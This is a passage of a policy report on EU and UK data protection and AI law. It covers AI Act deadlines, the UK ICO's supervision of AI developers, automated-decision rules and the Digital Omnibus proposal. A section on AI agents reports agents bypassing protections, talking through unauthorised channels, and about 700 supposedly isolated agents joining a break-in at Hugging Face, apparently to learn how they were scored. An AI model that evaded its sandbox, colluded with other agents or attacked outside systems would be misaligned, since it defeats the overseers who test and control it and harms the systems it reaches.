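Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the high-risk requirements because the technical standards and the authorities responsible for applying them were not ready. The dates below come mainly from the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | The act in general, apart from provisions with their own dates |
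| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models placed on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for Annex III systems, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices |

Article 13 is among the postponed requirements, so the bank can't yet invoke it against the scoring company. It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* lists exceptions to the act's general start date, but they don't mention Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. The 2026 regulation postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. On paper, then, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the date that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gave before the amendment.

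Article 86 probably has little practical effect before 2 December 2027. It covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. An applicant could argue that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which plainly includes credit scoring systems.

The transitional rule in Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle for her. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the requirements take effect, the act applies to its "operators" only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. Operators include deployers such as the bank. Read literally, the rule exempts the bank from Article 86 for every system now on the market, at least until December 2027.

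The exemption could last much longer. Under a recital in the amending regulation, it depends on when the first unit of the same type and model reached the EU market. A bank could buy a scoring system in 2029 and still benefit if the provider had first sold the unchanged design in 2027. A significant change to the design would end the exemption. Replacing the underlying language model would arguably count as one, and many AI products change in less than two years. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

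A court could reasonably reject the literal reading and interpret the exemption narrowly. The recital presents the transitional period mainly as a way to give providers time, and a bank doesn't need years to explain what part a score played in its own decision. Until a court adopts the narrow reading, someone refused a loan is better off relying on the GDPR, which already applies.

### What the model developer must report

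The American developer has duties under a separate part of the act, regardless of how its customers use the model. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations, while protecting trade secrets.

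This second duty is the main official way for the scoring company to get information from the developer. At a minimum, the developer must provide the model's architecture, the form of its inputs and outputs, and information about its training data. These would not explain the applicant's score. But if the developer had found that the model's stated reasons for its answers are often unreliable, that limitation would be worth passing on to the scoring company.

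Article 55 adds duties for providers of the most capable models, which the act treats as posing systemic risks. These providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The article mentions adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but not interpretability. However, it requires evaluation methods that reflect the state of the art, so regulators could come to expect interpretability work as its methods improve.

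Most of the relevant providers have signed a voluntary Code of Practice to show how they meet these duties, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The code's safety and security chapter calls for reports to the AI Office and, with exceptions, independent external evaluations. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model, including its source code.

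The refused applicant can't demand any of this material. An evaluation of whether the model could help someone build a weapon would not help her, but a finding that the model gives unreliable reasons might. She could benefit from that finding only if the developer told the scoring company and the scoring company told the bank.

The 2026 regulation gives the AI Office a further power over the AI systems it supervises, as distinct from models. The Office can order companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". This wording is broader than Article 86, which is limited to a decision about one person. The power would not normally cover the Munich company's product, because the AI Office mainly supervises systems built by the developer of the underlying model. National authorities supervise most others.

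### Passing an explanation down the chain

Günther and colleagues propose their explanation cards as one way to connect these duties. The provider, which can test the system thoroughly, would produce a card for each decision as part of the information it gives the deployer under Article 13. The deployer would then use the card to write its explanation to the person affected. Software could fill in most of the text from a template.

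An example built from German credit data uses a decision tree, a model that sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions. On the card, a refused applicant finds advice to open a savings account and save at least 100 German marks. According to the card, this advice holds as long as she does not open a current account. Her housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or a change in the number of her dependants could alter the result.

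An ordinary counterfactual would have covered only the savings. From the card, she also learns that opening a current account, which most people would consider harmless, could invalidate the advice, and that the model gives the same result to similar applicants younger than 26.5. This suggests that the model treats people differently above and below that age, which could help someone who suspects age discrimination. A provider may resist issuing such cards because they reveal some of the model's cut-offs.

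A card for SHAP is more technical. Günther and colleagues designed one for a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease. It shows the SHAP values for age among the 50 most similar patients, and two lines marking the smallest and largest change in the prediction when only age changes. The doctor can use the SHAP values to judge how age affects the prediction if the lines are close together, but the values are a poor guide if the lines are far apart.

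The underlying mathematics shows why this check is necessary. SHAP values describe a model well when it is additive, meaning that its output is a sum of separate effects, one for each input. Most models aren't, but they can be nearly additive for a group of similar people. Günther and colleagues prove that if each SHAP value has a variance of at most ε that its own input does not explain, then a simple sum can approximate the model with

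mean squared error ≤ d²ε

where *d* is the number of inputs. Suppose the model predicts a risk in percentage points, and the unexplained variation in each SHAP value has a standard deviation of 1 point, so ε = 1. With five inputs, the bound on the mean squared error is 25, which corresponds to a typical error of at most 5 points. With 20 inputs it is 400, or 20 points. The real error may be much smaller, but for a model with many inputs the guarantee soon becomes too weak to be useful. The card therefore also needs the direct check with the two lines.

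The cards have other limits, several of which Günther and colleagues acknowledge. A card can show that an explanation is unreliable, but it can't make a complicated model simple. Each explanation method and audience needs its own card design. The researchers have not yet tested whether applicants understand the cards or make fewer mistakes when using them.

The cards also work best with data in a table. The scoring company's system reads bank statements as text, and there is no obvious range of "similar" statements over which to guarantee the advice. The company could report that the score fell below 60 in 190 of 200 altered versions of the applicant's statements, but those results wouldn't guarantee the advice beyond the versions tested. The bank would also still have to trust that the provider ran the tests honestly.

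No official standard yet requires such cards. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are developing technical standards for high-risk systems. Once the EU publishes references to these standards, companies that follow them will be presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. A common format for explanations would be useful in the standards, because without one each bank has to negotiate its own with every provider.

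### The awaited joint guidelines

The Commission and the EDPB are preparing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR interact. In March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments* that officials would not delay the guidelines for the pending changes to the two laws and expected to publish a draft for consultation within months. In June, Roccia wrote in *A view from Brussels* that a draft could come soon and a final version by the end of the year. There was no sign of a published draft in early December 2026.

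Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the EDPB, described the planned guidelines at a conference in Dublin. They will cover transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability, with concrete examples. She said that meeting the AI Act's transparency requirements can help an organisation show accountability under the GDPR. According to Roccia, the guidelines could also let a deployer combine its fundamental rights assessment and its data protection impact assessment in one document.

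Stephan Geering, a privacy officer at the education technology company Blackboard, pointed out at the same event that transparency has different purposes in the two laws. Under the GDPR it lets people exercise their rights, while in the AI context it can help build trust in the technology. A bank could therefore have all the instructions Article 13 requires and still be unable to tell the applicant in Lille why she scored 68.

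## The UK regulator's supervision of ten AI developers

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. The government has long promised an AI bill, but none had appeared by early November 2026, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026). The UK therefore relies more on data protection law, and the data protection regulator, the ICO, deals directly with the companies that develop large models. A new Information Commission has just replaced the Information Commissioner's Office, but the initials remain in use. On 8 October 2026, the ICO announced that ten of these companies had changed how they handle personal data or had promised to.

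### What the developers changed

The ICO began consulting on generative AI in January 2024. Almond (2024), the ICO's executive director of regulatory risk, summed up the results in *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people*. The ICO had found a "serious lack of transparency" in the industry, especially about training data.

In 2025 the ICO set up a programme to supervise developers of foundation models, also called general-purpose models. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ICO chose 11 companies based on their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the UK market and their use of higher-risk training data. The ICO paused its work with one, xAI, when it opened a formal investigation into xAI's chatbot, Grok. The other ten are Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability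 AI.

According to *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026), the ICO expects developers that train models on personal data to identify a lawful basis, provide meaningful transparency, enable people to exercise their rights, and show that their safeguards materially reduce risk.

The known changes are modest. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* gives two examples. Anthropic updated its privacy policy for people who don't use its products, and now explains its separate purposes for processing their data at each stage of developing a model. Apple said it would add the purposes of its training data, its safety measures and its exclusion filters to its privacy documentation and its legitimate interests assessment. These changes to documents may help people decide whether to object, but they won't tell them what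 a model has learned about them.

The ICO also counts promised changes together with finished ones, and says it is monitoring whether the companies keep their promises. Its informal pressure has had stronger effects before. The ICO reports in *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026) that its dealings with Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta led to changes, including a halt to some processing until it was lawful.

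### No expectation about interpretability

*Mind the gap*, Jameson's comparison of the UK and EU positions, lists the five topics the ICO covered: transparency, lawful basis, people's rights, whether models contain personal data, and special category data. The list does not include interpretability or the explanation of outputs. "Transparency" here means telling people how a developer uses their data, so a developer could meet the expectation without knowing how its model produces an answer.

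Better interpretability would still make some of the problems the ICO leaves open easier to solve. The clearest example is removing a person's data from a model that has already trained on it, which the ICO accepts is an unresolved problem, according to Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*. The law firm Bristows explains that this is hard because training datasets are vast and unstructured, often without the identifiers that would help a developer find one person's data, and because retraining a model after every request would cost far too much.

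Suppose a retired nurse asks a developer to remove an old disciplinary case from its chatbot. The developer can exclude the relevant web pages from future training and block answers that contain her name. But these steps don't change the current model's weights, so a question about "the nurse suspended at that hospital in 2009" might get past the block. To show that the information was gone, the developer would have to find how the model represents it, change that part of the model, and check that no other question brings it back, which nobody can yet do reliably for any person who asks.

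The expectation about safeguards is easier to meet by testing the model's outputs alone. If testers extract personal data in 40 of 1,000 attempts without a filter and in 4 of 1,000 with it, the filter has cut the success rate by 90%. The developer can show this without examining the model's activations, but might need to examine them to find out whether a new kind of attack could recover the data behind the filter. Poireault reports that the ICO sees growing evidence that people can extract training data, including passwords and email signatures.

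Special category data pose an even harder problem. Jameson points out that no exception to the ban on processing them fits model development neatly, yet a developer that collects much of the web will almost certainly collect some. The EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping suggest that incidental collection may fall outside the ban, depending on the case. To qualify, the processing must resemble a search engine's activity, the collection must be unintentional and hard to foresee, and the developer must take measures against spreading the data.

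The ICO acknowledges that current training practices "present technical challenges" for compliance, and it is raising the matter with the government. It has told developers what the law expects while conceding that they may not be able to do all of it, and their models remain in use. Stopping their use would be drastic, but without a deadline or a technical standard, the developers have limited reason to solve the removal problem quickly.

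### UK rules on automated decisions since February 2026

The ICO's expectations of developers concern training. If a company uses a model to make a decision about a person, the duty to explain comes from Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. These replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026 under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (DUAA) and do not apply retroactively, as Privacy Laws & Business' *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains.

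Unlike the EU, the UK now generally allows significant, solely automated decisions if the controller has a lawful basis and provides safeguards. A British ride-hailing company could therefore rely on legitimate interest to suspend a driver automatically, without showing that the suspension was necessary for its contract with the driver, but it would have to provide the safeguards afterwards.

Article 22A, in the chapter *Rights of the data subject*, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, the use of software to evaluate or predict things about a person. Article 22D lets a government minister, with Parliament's approval, specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement or a significant effect.

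Article 22B keeps two restrictions on solely automated decisions. Such a decision may use special category data only with explicit consent, or if a contract or a law provides a ground and there is also a substantial public interest. The controller also may not base the decision on a "recognised legitimate interest", which is a purpose, such as preventing crime, that the law approves in advance. A chatbot developer might be able to use that basis to scan conversations for planned attacks, but could not use it to ban users without human review.

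Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the controller must give the person information about the decision, let her make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention if she wants it.

The ICO's most recent guidance on these articles is a draft of 31 March 2026, and consultation closed on 29 May. The previous version remains available until the new one is final, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice is to follow, but it needs secondary legislation first, as WiredGov's *ICO publishes update to government on economic growth commitments* reported in February.

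#### What the draft requires a company to explain

In its draft *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the ICO says a company must explain how and why it reached its decision about the specific person. Repeating the general privacy notice is not enough. A loan applicant, for example, might need to know which data the system processed, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified.

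The company must provide this without waiting for a request. The ICO's *What rights do people have?* (2026) sets out three occasions for giving information: when the company collects the data, when the person asks for their data, and when the company makes the decision. In the EU, CK had to ask Dun & Bradstreet for an explanation and then go to court over it. UK courts may take the CJEU's judgment in her case into account but do not have to follow it, because it came after Brexit. The ICO will still expect a similar explanation under Article 22C if the draft becomes final.

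An explanation should avoid overly technical accounts of algorithms or code. But the company must understand the rules or factors behind its decisions well enough to explain them, and should use a system that produces an audit trail of the "key decision points". This suits a decision tree, where each point is a question with a recorded answer, but a neural network has no such points. A bank could log the inputs, model version, score and cut-off, and run counterfactual tests. A log of every activation would also be an audit trail, but it would not explain the decision to anyone.

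The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) treats an automatic freeze on a bank account for suspected fraud as potentially significant, so a protective purpose does not exempt a system in the UK either. When a decision affects some people much more than others, the ICO advises companies to give everyone the safeguards unless they can confidently separate the two groups. A chatbot developer rarely knows which users depend on their accounts for work, so on this advice it should explain every automatic ban.

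The ICO says that a system is not making a decision if it only applies a simple rule that a person set in advance, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. That is sensible for payment cards, but a company that automatically suspends drivers for too many long trips could argue that its staff made the decision when they wrote the rule. A better reading is that the software evaluates each driver's record, which the ICO does treat as a decision. The ICO should state this in its final guidance, because simple rules can also take away people's income.

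Articles 22B and 22C do not apply to decisions with human involvement. The ICO wants a qualified person to assess every decision before it takes effect, so spot checks do not count. As under the EU's rules, a company that adds a real reviewer therefore no longer owes the person affected a specific explanation.

In *Transparency and safeguards*, which covers recruitment, the ICO found that an employer was not transparent enough because a candidate could not find out what tools it used or how they worked. The employer also had not met the safeguards, because it gave the candidate no specific information about the decisions.

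### The guidance written with the Alan Turing Institute

Older guidance on explaining AI goes beyond solely automated decisions. The ICO wrote it with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, for organisations that use AI to make *or support* decisions about people. Local Government Lawyer's *Information Commissioner consults on draft guidance for explaining use of AI* reports that the draft set out four principles, starting with transparency. The ICO published the final version in May 2020. It distinguishes six types of explanation, which would give a refused loan applicant different things:

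| Type | What the applicant would learn |
|---|---|
| Rationale | Why the system scored her as it did |
| Responsibility | Who developed and runs the system, and whom to ask for a review |
| Data | Which data about her it used, and what data trained it |
| Fairness | How the bank checks that it treats groups of people fairly |
| Safety and performance | How accurate, reliable, secure and robust it is |
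| Impact | How the bank considered the effects on her and on society |

The heading "safety and performance" is the part of UK data protection guidance closest to the concerns of AI safety researchers, but the overlap is small. The bank could tell the applicant that its model is right about 94% of borrowers, that it retests the model every month, and that it blocks attempts to manipulate the inputs. These facts all concern whether the system works reliably. A safety team looking for hidden aims asks whether a model that performs well in tests would behave differently elsewhere. A developer could report such findings under this heading, but the guidance neither requires nor recommends it.

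The guidance that the ICO wrote with the Turing Institute appears to stand. The ICO has said it will withdraw its previous guidance on automated decisions once the new version is final, but that notice does not mention the Turing document. The document was never binding, as Mondaq's *ICO Publishes Draft Guidance On Explaining Decisions Made With AI* noted at the draft stage, and its account of the law predates Articles 22A to 22D. A company can still use its six types to plan an explanation, but the legal requirements are in the current text of the law.

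### When an AI agent mishandles personal data

An AI agent is a system that uses tools and websites to carry out tasks with limited supervision. According to DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026), the ICO has asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and uses of agents. Some agents had reportedly bypassed protections, communicated through unauthorised channels and accessed outside systems, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

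The ICO also asked developers, users and experts to submit evidence by 20 November. Heaton describes six themes: security, transparency, accountability, automated decisions, fairness and purpose, and lawfulness. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, adds that the questions also cover logging and who counts as the controller. The answers will inform future guidance and the statutory code.

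Nevinson's statement follows from existing law, because the GDPR places duties on organisations and an agent is not an organisation. An earlier ICO report on agents, quoted in JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*, makes the same point and gives the practical reason that organisations can control what an agent is authorised to do and what information it can reach.

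Suppose a lettings agency uses an AI agent to arrange repairs. A tenant has sent the agency a medical letter to support her request for a grab rail. When the AI agent emails a plumber about a leak, it attaches the letter. This discloses her health data to someone who has no reason to see it. As the controller, the agency must normally report a breach like this to the ICO within 72 hours, describing what happened, the likely consequences and what it is doing about them.

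The agency must keep data secure and be able to demonstrate that it does. No provision requires it to say why the agent attached the letter, but it can hardly promise that the breach won't recur without some idea of the cause. The depth of explanation required depends on the remedy.

The log shows that the plumber asked for "all documents for this address" in the previous email. The agency runs the task 50 times with that sentence and 50 times without it, and the agent attaches the letter 41 times with it and twice without it. The sentence is clearly the main cause, but the two failures without it remain unexplained. Investigating them could take months, so the agency would do better to remove the agent's access to medical letters, which would fix the problem whatever the cause. The agent doesn't need those letters to arrange repairs.

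This remedy works less well if an agent gets round the limits themselves. The organisation then needs to know whether the agent misread an instruction, found a gap in the limits by accident, or pursued an aim that would lead it to look for another way round them. METR, which evaluates AI models and is not a data protection authority, tried to answer that kind of question in its independent investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, published in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored.

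The ICO has the power to obtain something similar. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, it can require controllers and processors to answer questions and let it inspect their systems. If it suspects a breach, it can demand information from anyone, including a model developer that is neither controller nor processor. The Data (Use and Access) Act added a power to make a controller or processor commission a technical report from an expert the ICO approves. That power would be well suited to getting a report on why an agent bypassed a safeguard, if personal data were involved.

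In the Leeds case, though, the ICO could order such a report from the agency, which cannot see the model's activations. If the developer only supplied the model, the ICO could question it but could not make it commission a report. The developer's answers might rest on the agent's written reasoning, which Anthropic's tests suggest is not always reliable. A regulator should therefore ask for the log of the agent's actions and the results of repeated runs before asking for the agent's explanation.

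The tenant has fewer rights than the regulator. The agency must tell her about the breach and its likely consequences if the risk to her is high. She cannot demand an explanation under Article 22C, because nobody made a significant decision about her. She could demand one if the agent had refused her application for a flat.

### The ICO and the AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute, a research body within the UK government's technology department, has the technical expertise to study why an AI agent acts as it does. Its staff include interpretability researchers, and it tests advanced models, often before release, for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It was founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute.

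It has no legal power to demand access to a model. Developers give it access under voluntary agreements, as they do with the assessors who work inside their companies, and can limit or withdraw that access. In 2024 ministers planned to make such agreements legally binding, but that depended on the AI bill, which has not appeared.

The ICO, by contrast, can compel answers, order a company to stop processing data, and impose fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. But these powers apply only when personal data is involved. If an agent escaped its test environment and damaged a water company's control system without processing information about anyone, the ICO would probably have no case, even though the Institute would be very interested in the incident.

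The Institute could help the ICO judge a developer's technical answers where both bodies have an interest. But developers share models and findings with the Institute voluntarily, and they might share less if they expected the results to reach a regulator that can fine them. The ICO can partly avoid this problem by using its own power to order an expert report.

The Institute must itself comply with data protection law. If it runs an agent that reaches real people's accounts, it may be the controller for that processing, and the ICO can put the same questions to it as to OpenAI or Anthropic.

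## The EU proposal to change the rules on automated decisions and AI data

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed two laws, both known as the Digital Omnibus. One amended the AI Act, and the EU adopted it in the summer of 2026. The other would amend the GDPR, along with rules on cookies, business data and the reporting of security incidents. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), its advertised benefit is a saving of 5 billion euros by 2029. It is still a proposal, so the current GDPR still applies.

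### Current and proposed wording

The member states agreed on the Council's position on the GDPR changes on 21 October 2026. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes most of the Council's changes. The digital rights network EDRi covers Article 22 in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

| Subject | GDPR today | Commission's proposal | Council's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions (Article 22) | People have a right not to be subject to significant, solely automated decisions, except for a contract, under a law or with explicit consent | Allows these decisions only on the same three grounds, but a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it | The first draft dropped the change |
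| Legitimate interest for AI (new Article 88c, now 88bis) | No special rule, so the general test applies | Controllers may rely on it to develop and operate AI, with extra safeguards and an unconditional right to object | Controllers may rely on it to develop and operate AI, with safeguards and the ordinary right to object |
| Leftover sensitive data (Article 9) | Prohibited unless an exception applies, with no general exception for AI | Controllers must try to avoid such data and remove what they find, or shield it if removal takes disproportionate effort | Covers only incidental leftovers, which controllers must delete, or shield if deletion is technically impossible |
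| Access requests (Article 12) | Controllers may refuse or charge for "manifestly unfounded or excessive" requests | They may also do so if someone abuses the right for purposes other than protecting her data | Makes it easier to refuse unfounded or excessive requests |
| Personal data (Article 4) | Any information relating to an identified or identifiable person | Data are not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use | Keeps the definition but adds Article 25a on pseudonymised data |

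### Automated refusals

The Commission's version of Article 22 would remove one of the main objections to automated decisions under the contract exception, which is that a human could have made them. For example, it would no longer matter that a small team could have reviewed Uber's deactivations. A bank could automate its loan refusals without explaining why its staff couldn't make them, but it would still have to show that the decision was necessary for the contract.

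Under the proposal, a refused applicant would keep her rights to an explanation, to human intervention and to contest the result. The change could also give more people a firm right to an explanation. Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 applicants a year and its staff properly review every refusal. None of these applicants has that right under the GDPR. If the change led the bank to stop the reviews, all 10,000 would gain the right, but they would lose a reviewer who might have caught a mistake before the refusal.

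The change would not affect interpretability tests, because they involve no decision about users. It would help a developer that automatically bans users when a probe raises an alarm, because the developer could rely on the contract exception even if it had enough staff to check every alarm.

The Commission's wording seems to have little support left. EDRi welcomed its removal from the Council's first draft. Neither Cornelißen nor White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, mentions its return in the October text. A June draft report by two parliamentary committees also largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

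### Access requests with another purpose

Companies can reasonably object to access requests from people hoping that the company will mishandle the request and have to pay compensation. The Commission's wording would cover these requests, but it could also cover requests made for better reasons.

An applicant who asks a bank why its system refused her can say she wants to contest the decision, which is a right under the GDPR. Her position is weaker if she says she is considering a discrimination claim, because the bank could argue that this is a purpose other than protecting her data. In *FT v DW* (2023), the CJEU held that a patient who wanted his dental records to prepare a claim did not have to give a reason for his request. The proposed wording would give controllers an argument for refusing requests like his.

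Workers are particularly vulnerable to the proposed changes. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) describes a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded the proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights. The article gives the example of Uber drivers who used access requests to defend their rights as workers. Under the proposed wording, Ola could have argued that the drivers who asked about its fraud scores were pursuing a labour dispute instead of a data protection complaint. But workers often can't tell whether they have a data protection complaint until they know what the software does with their data.

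A rule limited to bad-faith requests would deal with the abuse without affecting these drivers. The EDPB and the EDPS also support the aim but want better wording, according to MediaLaws' *The EDPB and the EDPS issue a second joint opinion*. Cornelißen notes that the Council's announcement leaves open how much easier it would become to refuse requests.

The change would mean that safety teams have to answer fewer requests for stored findings about users. For example, a developer might refuse to give a journalist the descriptions its tools had produced from her conversations, on the ground that she wanted them for an article. This would save the safety team some work but make it harder for outsiders to find out what developers record about users.

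### Whether safety work is "development" or "operation"

The GDPR does not define "development" or "operation" of AI. Testing before release fits the ordinary meaning of development, and the Commission's clause on sensitive data supports this reading because it refers to data used for training, testing or validation. Using a probe to monitor conversations with a released chatbot is part of operating the chatbot.

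Some safety work doesn't clearly count as developing or operating AI. A researcher might study a model that its developer has withdrawn, or compare interpretability methods for a paper. An outside assessor neither develops nor operates the model. But the proposal covers processing "in the context of" development and operation, which is probably broad enough to include an assessor whose findings affect a release. It is less likely to cover research on a withdrawn model unless the results will help build the next one.

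The classification has limited effect, because a safety team can already rely on legitimate interest. The new article would mainly confirm that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest. The team would still have to show that it needs the data and pass the balancing test.

As Cornelißen explains, the balancing test remains because it is part of legitimate interest under Article 6. *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"* (2026), by the privacy organisation noyb, instead describes processing in the context of AI as automatically lawful under the Council's text. noyb's founder, Max Schrems, says Google, Meta and Microsoft could use decades of collected data "with almost no limits". These claims overstate the legal change, but courts and authorities may find it harder to rule against AI developers once the law names their activity as a reason for processing data.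 The rule would also affect people who have never used a chatbot.

noyb's criticism of the safeguards is stronger. The Council's text refers to the right to object in Article 21 and the duty to take technical and organisational measures in Article 24, both of which already apply. The Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object, which would have given people more control over the use of their data for training.

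That unconditional right would have caused problems for safety monitoring, however. Someone planning a cyberattack could have objected to the probe, and the developer would have had to stop monitoring him, whereas under Article 21 it can continue if it has compelling grounds. Studies of a model's internals would have been less affected, because if 2% of users objected, the researchers could have drawn their sample from the other 98%. Lawmakers could give people an unconditional right to object to training while keeping the Article 21 right for security monitoring.

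The article would also help a bank that uses an AI system to score applicants, because scoring counts as operating the system. It would not authorise an automatic refusal, which must still meet Article 22. In the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), a collection of governments' comments, Latvia objected that special rules for a single technology undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. In lending, the article could give a clearer legal basis to the bank whose system is harder to explain. A bank with a neural network could cite it, but a bank with a simple formula written by its staff could not, because such software is not AI under the AI Act.

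Some compliance professionals also dislike the proposal. *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reports that 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services opposed letting organisations develop and operate AI with personal data without first getting consent. The survey is small, and legitimate interest already allows some of this processing without consent, so the result is better evidence of unease about AI than of a judgment on the article's wording.

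### Sensitive data that filters miss

The exception for leftover sensitive data would solve a problem for safety teams. Suppose a team samples 20,000 real conversations to study deception, and 1,000 of them mention someone's health. A filter removes 95% of those, leaving 50. Today, no exception to the ban on processing health data clearly covers these 50. The Commission's exception would cover them if the team removed any it found. Cornelißen describes the Council's exception in terms of training data, so it is less certain to cover a test sample.

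The exception would not cover a team that deliberately selected conversations about suicide to study how the model responds. It is also doubtful that the exception would cover a live probe. The developer doesn't want users' health data, but knows that people will mention their illnesses every day and can't remove this information before the probe scores it.

Better interpretability could also create more duties for developers. If researchers found a direction in a model's activations that responded to a named mayor's cancer, the developer would know that the model contained health data about her. It would then have to remove the data or, if that was not feasible, keep it out of the model's answers. The final text could require a reasonable search, so that developers could not avoid this duty simply by not looking.

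The duty to shield leftover data would also limit what a developer could send to an outside assessor. Both versions would require the developer to withhold from third parties any sensitive data it cannot remove. Under the GDPR, an independent assessor is a third party, but a processor, which handles data on the developer's instructions, is not. The developer could therefore let an assessor examine the data under those instructions but not for the assessor's own investigation, which would favour less independent assessments.

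The exception could give a refused applicant a new argument. Suppose a payment to a fertility clinic appears in her bank statements and lowers her credit score. The bank asked for statements rather than health data, so it might argue that it holds this information only incidentally. But the Commission's text would still require the bank to remove such data or stop the system using it to produce outputs, including credit scores. If the bank's explanation showed that her score would be higher without the payment, she would have evidence of a breach.

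### Activations sent to an outside assessor

The dispute over the definition of personal data matters most when a developer shares data. Mondaq's *digital omnibus a victory for technology or commerciality* quotes the Commission's addition, under which information "is not necessarily personal data for every other person or entity" merely because someone else can identify the person. The article describes this as arguably a clarification in line with *EDPS v SRB*, the CJEU judgment on pseudonymised data.

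In Joint Opinion 2/2026, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) strongly urged lawmakers not to adopt the change. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who heads the EDPS, said the change contradicted the CJEU's case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. The disagreement is partly about later recipients. Under the Commission's text, data would not become personal for their holder merely because a later recipient might be able to identify someone, but the court has held that data can become personal when their holder gives them to someone who can identify the person.

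The Council's Article 25a is closer to the court's position on this point. Pseudonymised data are not personal for a third party that cannot identify anyone, but passing them on to someone who can again counts as processing personal data. Processors are always subject to the GDPR.

Suppose a developer sends an assessor the activations for 10,000 conversations, without names or account numbers, but keeps the conversations. The activations remain personal data for the developer, which can match them to users. Whether they are also personal data for the assessor would depend on what other information it had and what it did with the activations.

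| Assessor's situation | Commission's text | Council's text |
|---|---|---|
| Has only the activations and cannot identify anyone | Not personal | Not personal |
| Also has tools that turn them into text revealing who a user is | Personal | Personal |
| Analyses them on the developer's instructions | Arguably not personal if it cannot identify anyone | Personal |
| Cannot identify anyone, but publishes the activations for others who can | Arguably not personal for the assessor | Publication is processing of personal data |

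The first situation is of limited use for safety research, because an assessor usually needs the model or other tools to interpret the activations. A tool that describes activations in words might show that a user is a judge in Ghent going through a divorce, and the assessor might then identify her with a web search. The more an assessor can learn from the activations, the weaker its claim that they are anonymous. Publishing the activations is risky under either version, since the developer could match them to the conversations it kept.

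The Commission's definition could also leave a refused applicant with fewer companies to ask for an explanation. If a bank sent her financial data to an independent scoring company under a random number, and the company could not identify her, the data would not be personal for that company, so she could not use the GDPR to ask how it calculated her score. The bank would still have to explain an automatic refusal to her, but it might know little about the scoring method. The Council's rule would have much the same effect, except where the company was the bank's processor.

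Business groups wanted the new definition because they hoped to know in advance when the GDPR applies. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained in June that much of the reform had moved from binding articles into recitals and EDPB guidance. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, similarly predicted more uncertainty and greater dependence on non-binding guidance. The criticism is reasonable, because an assessor deciding whether to accept a set of activations would prefer a rule to guidance that might change. But under the Commission's definition, the assessor would still have had to do the hardest part, which is working out which means of identification it was "reasonably likely" to use.

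### Progress in the Council and Parliament

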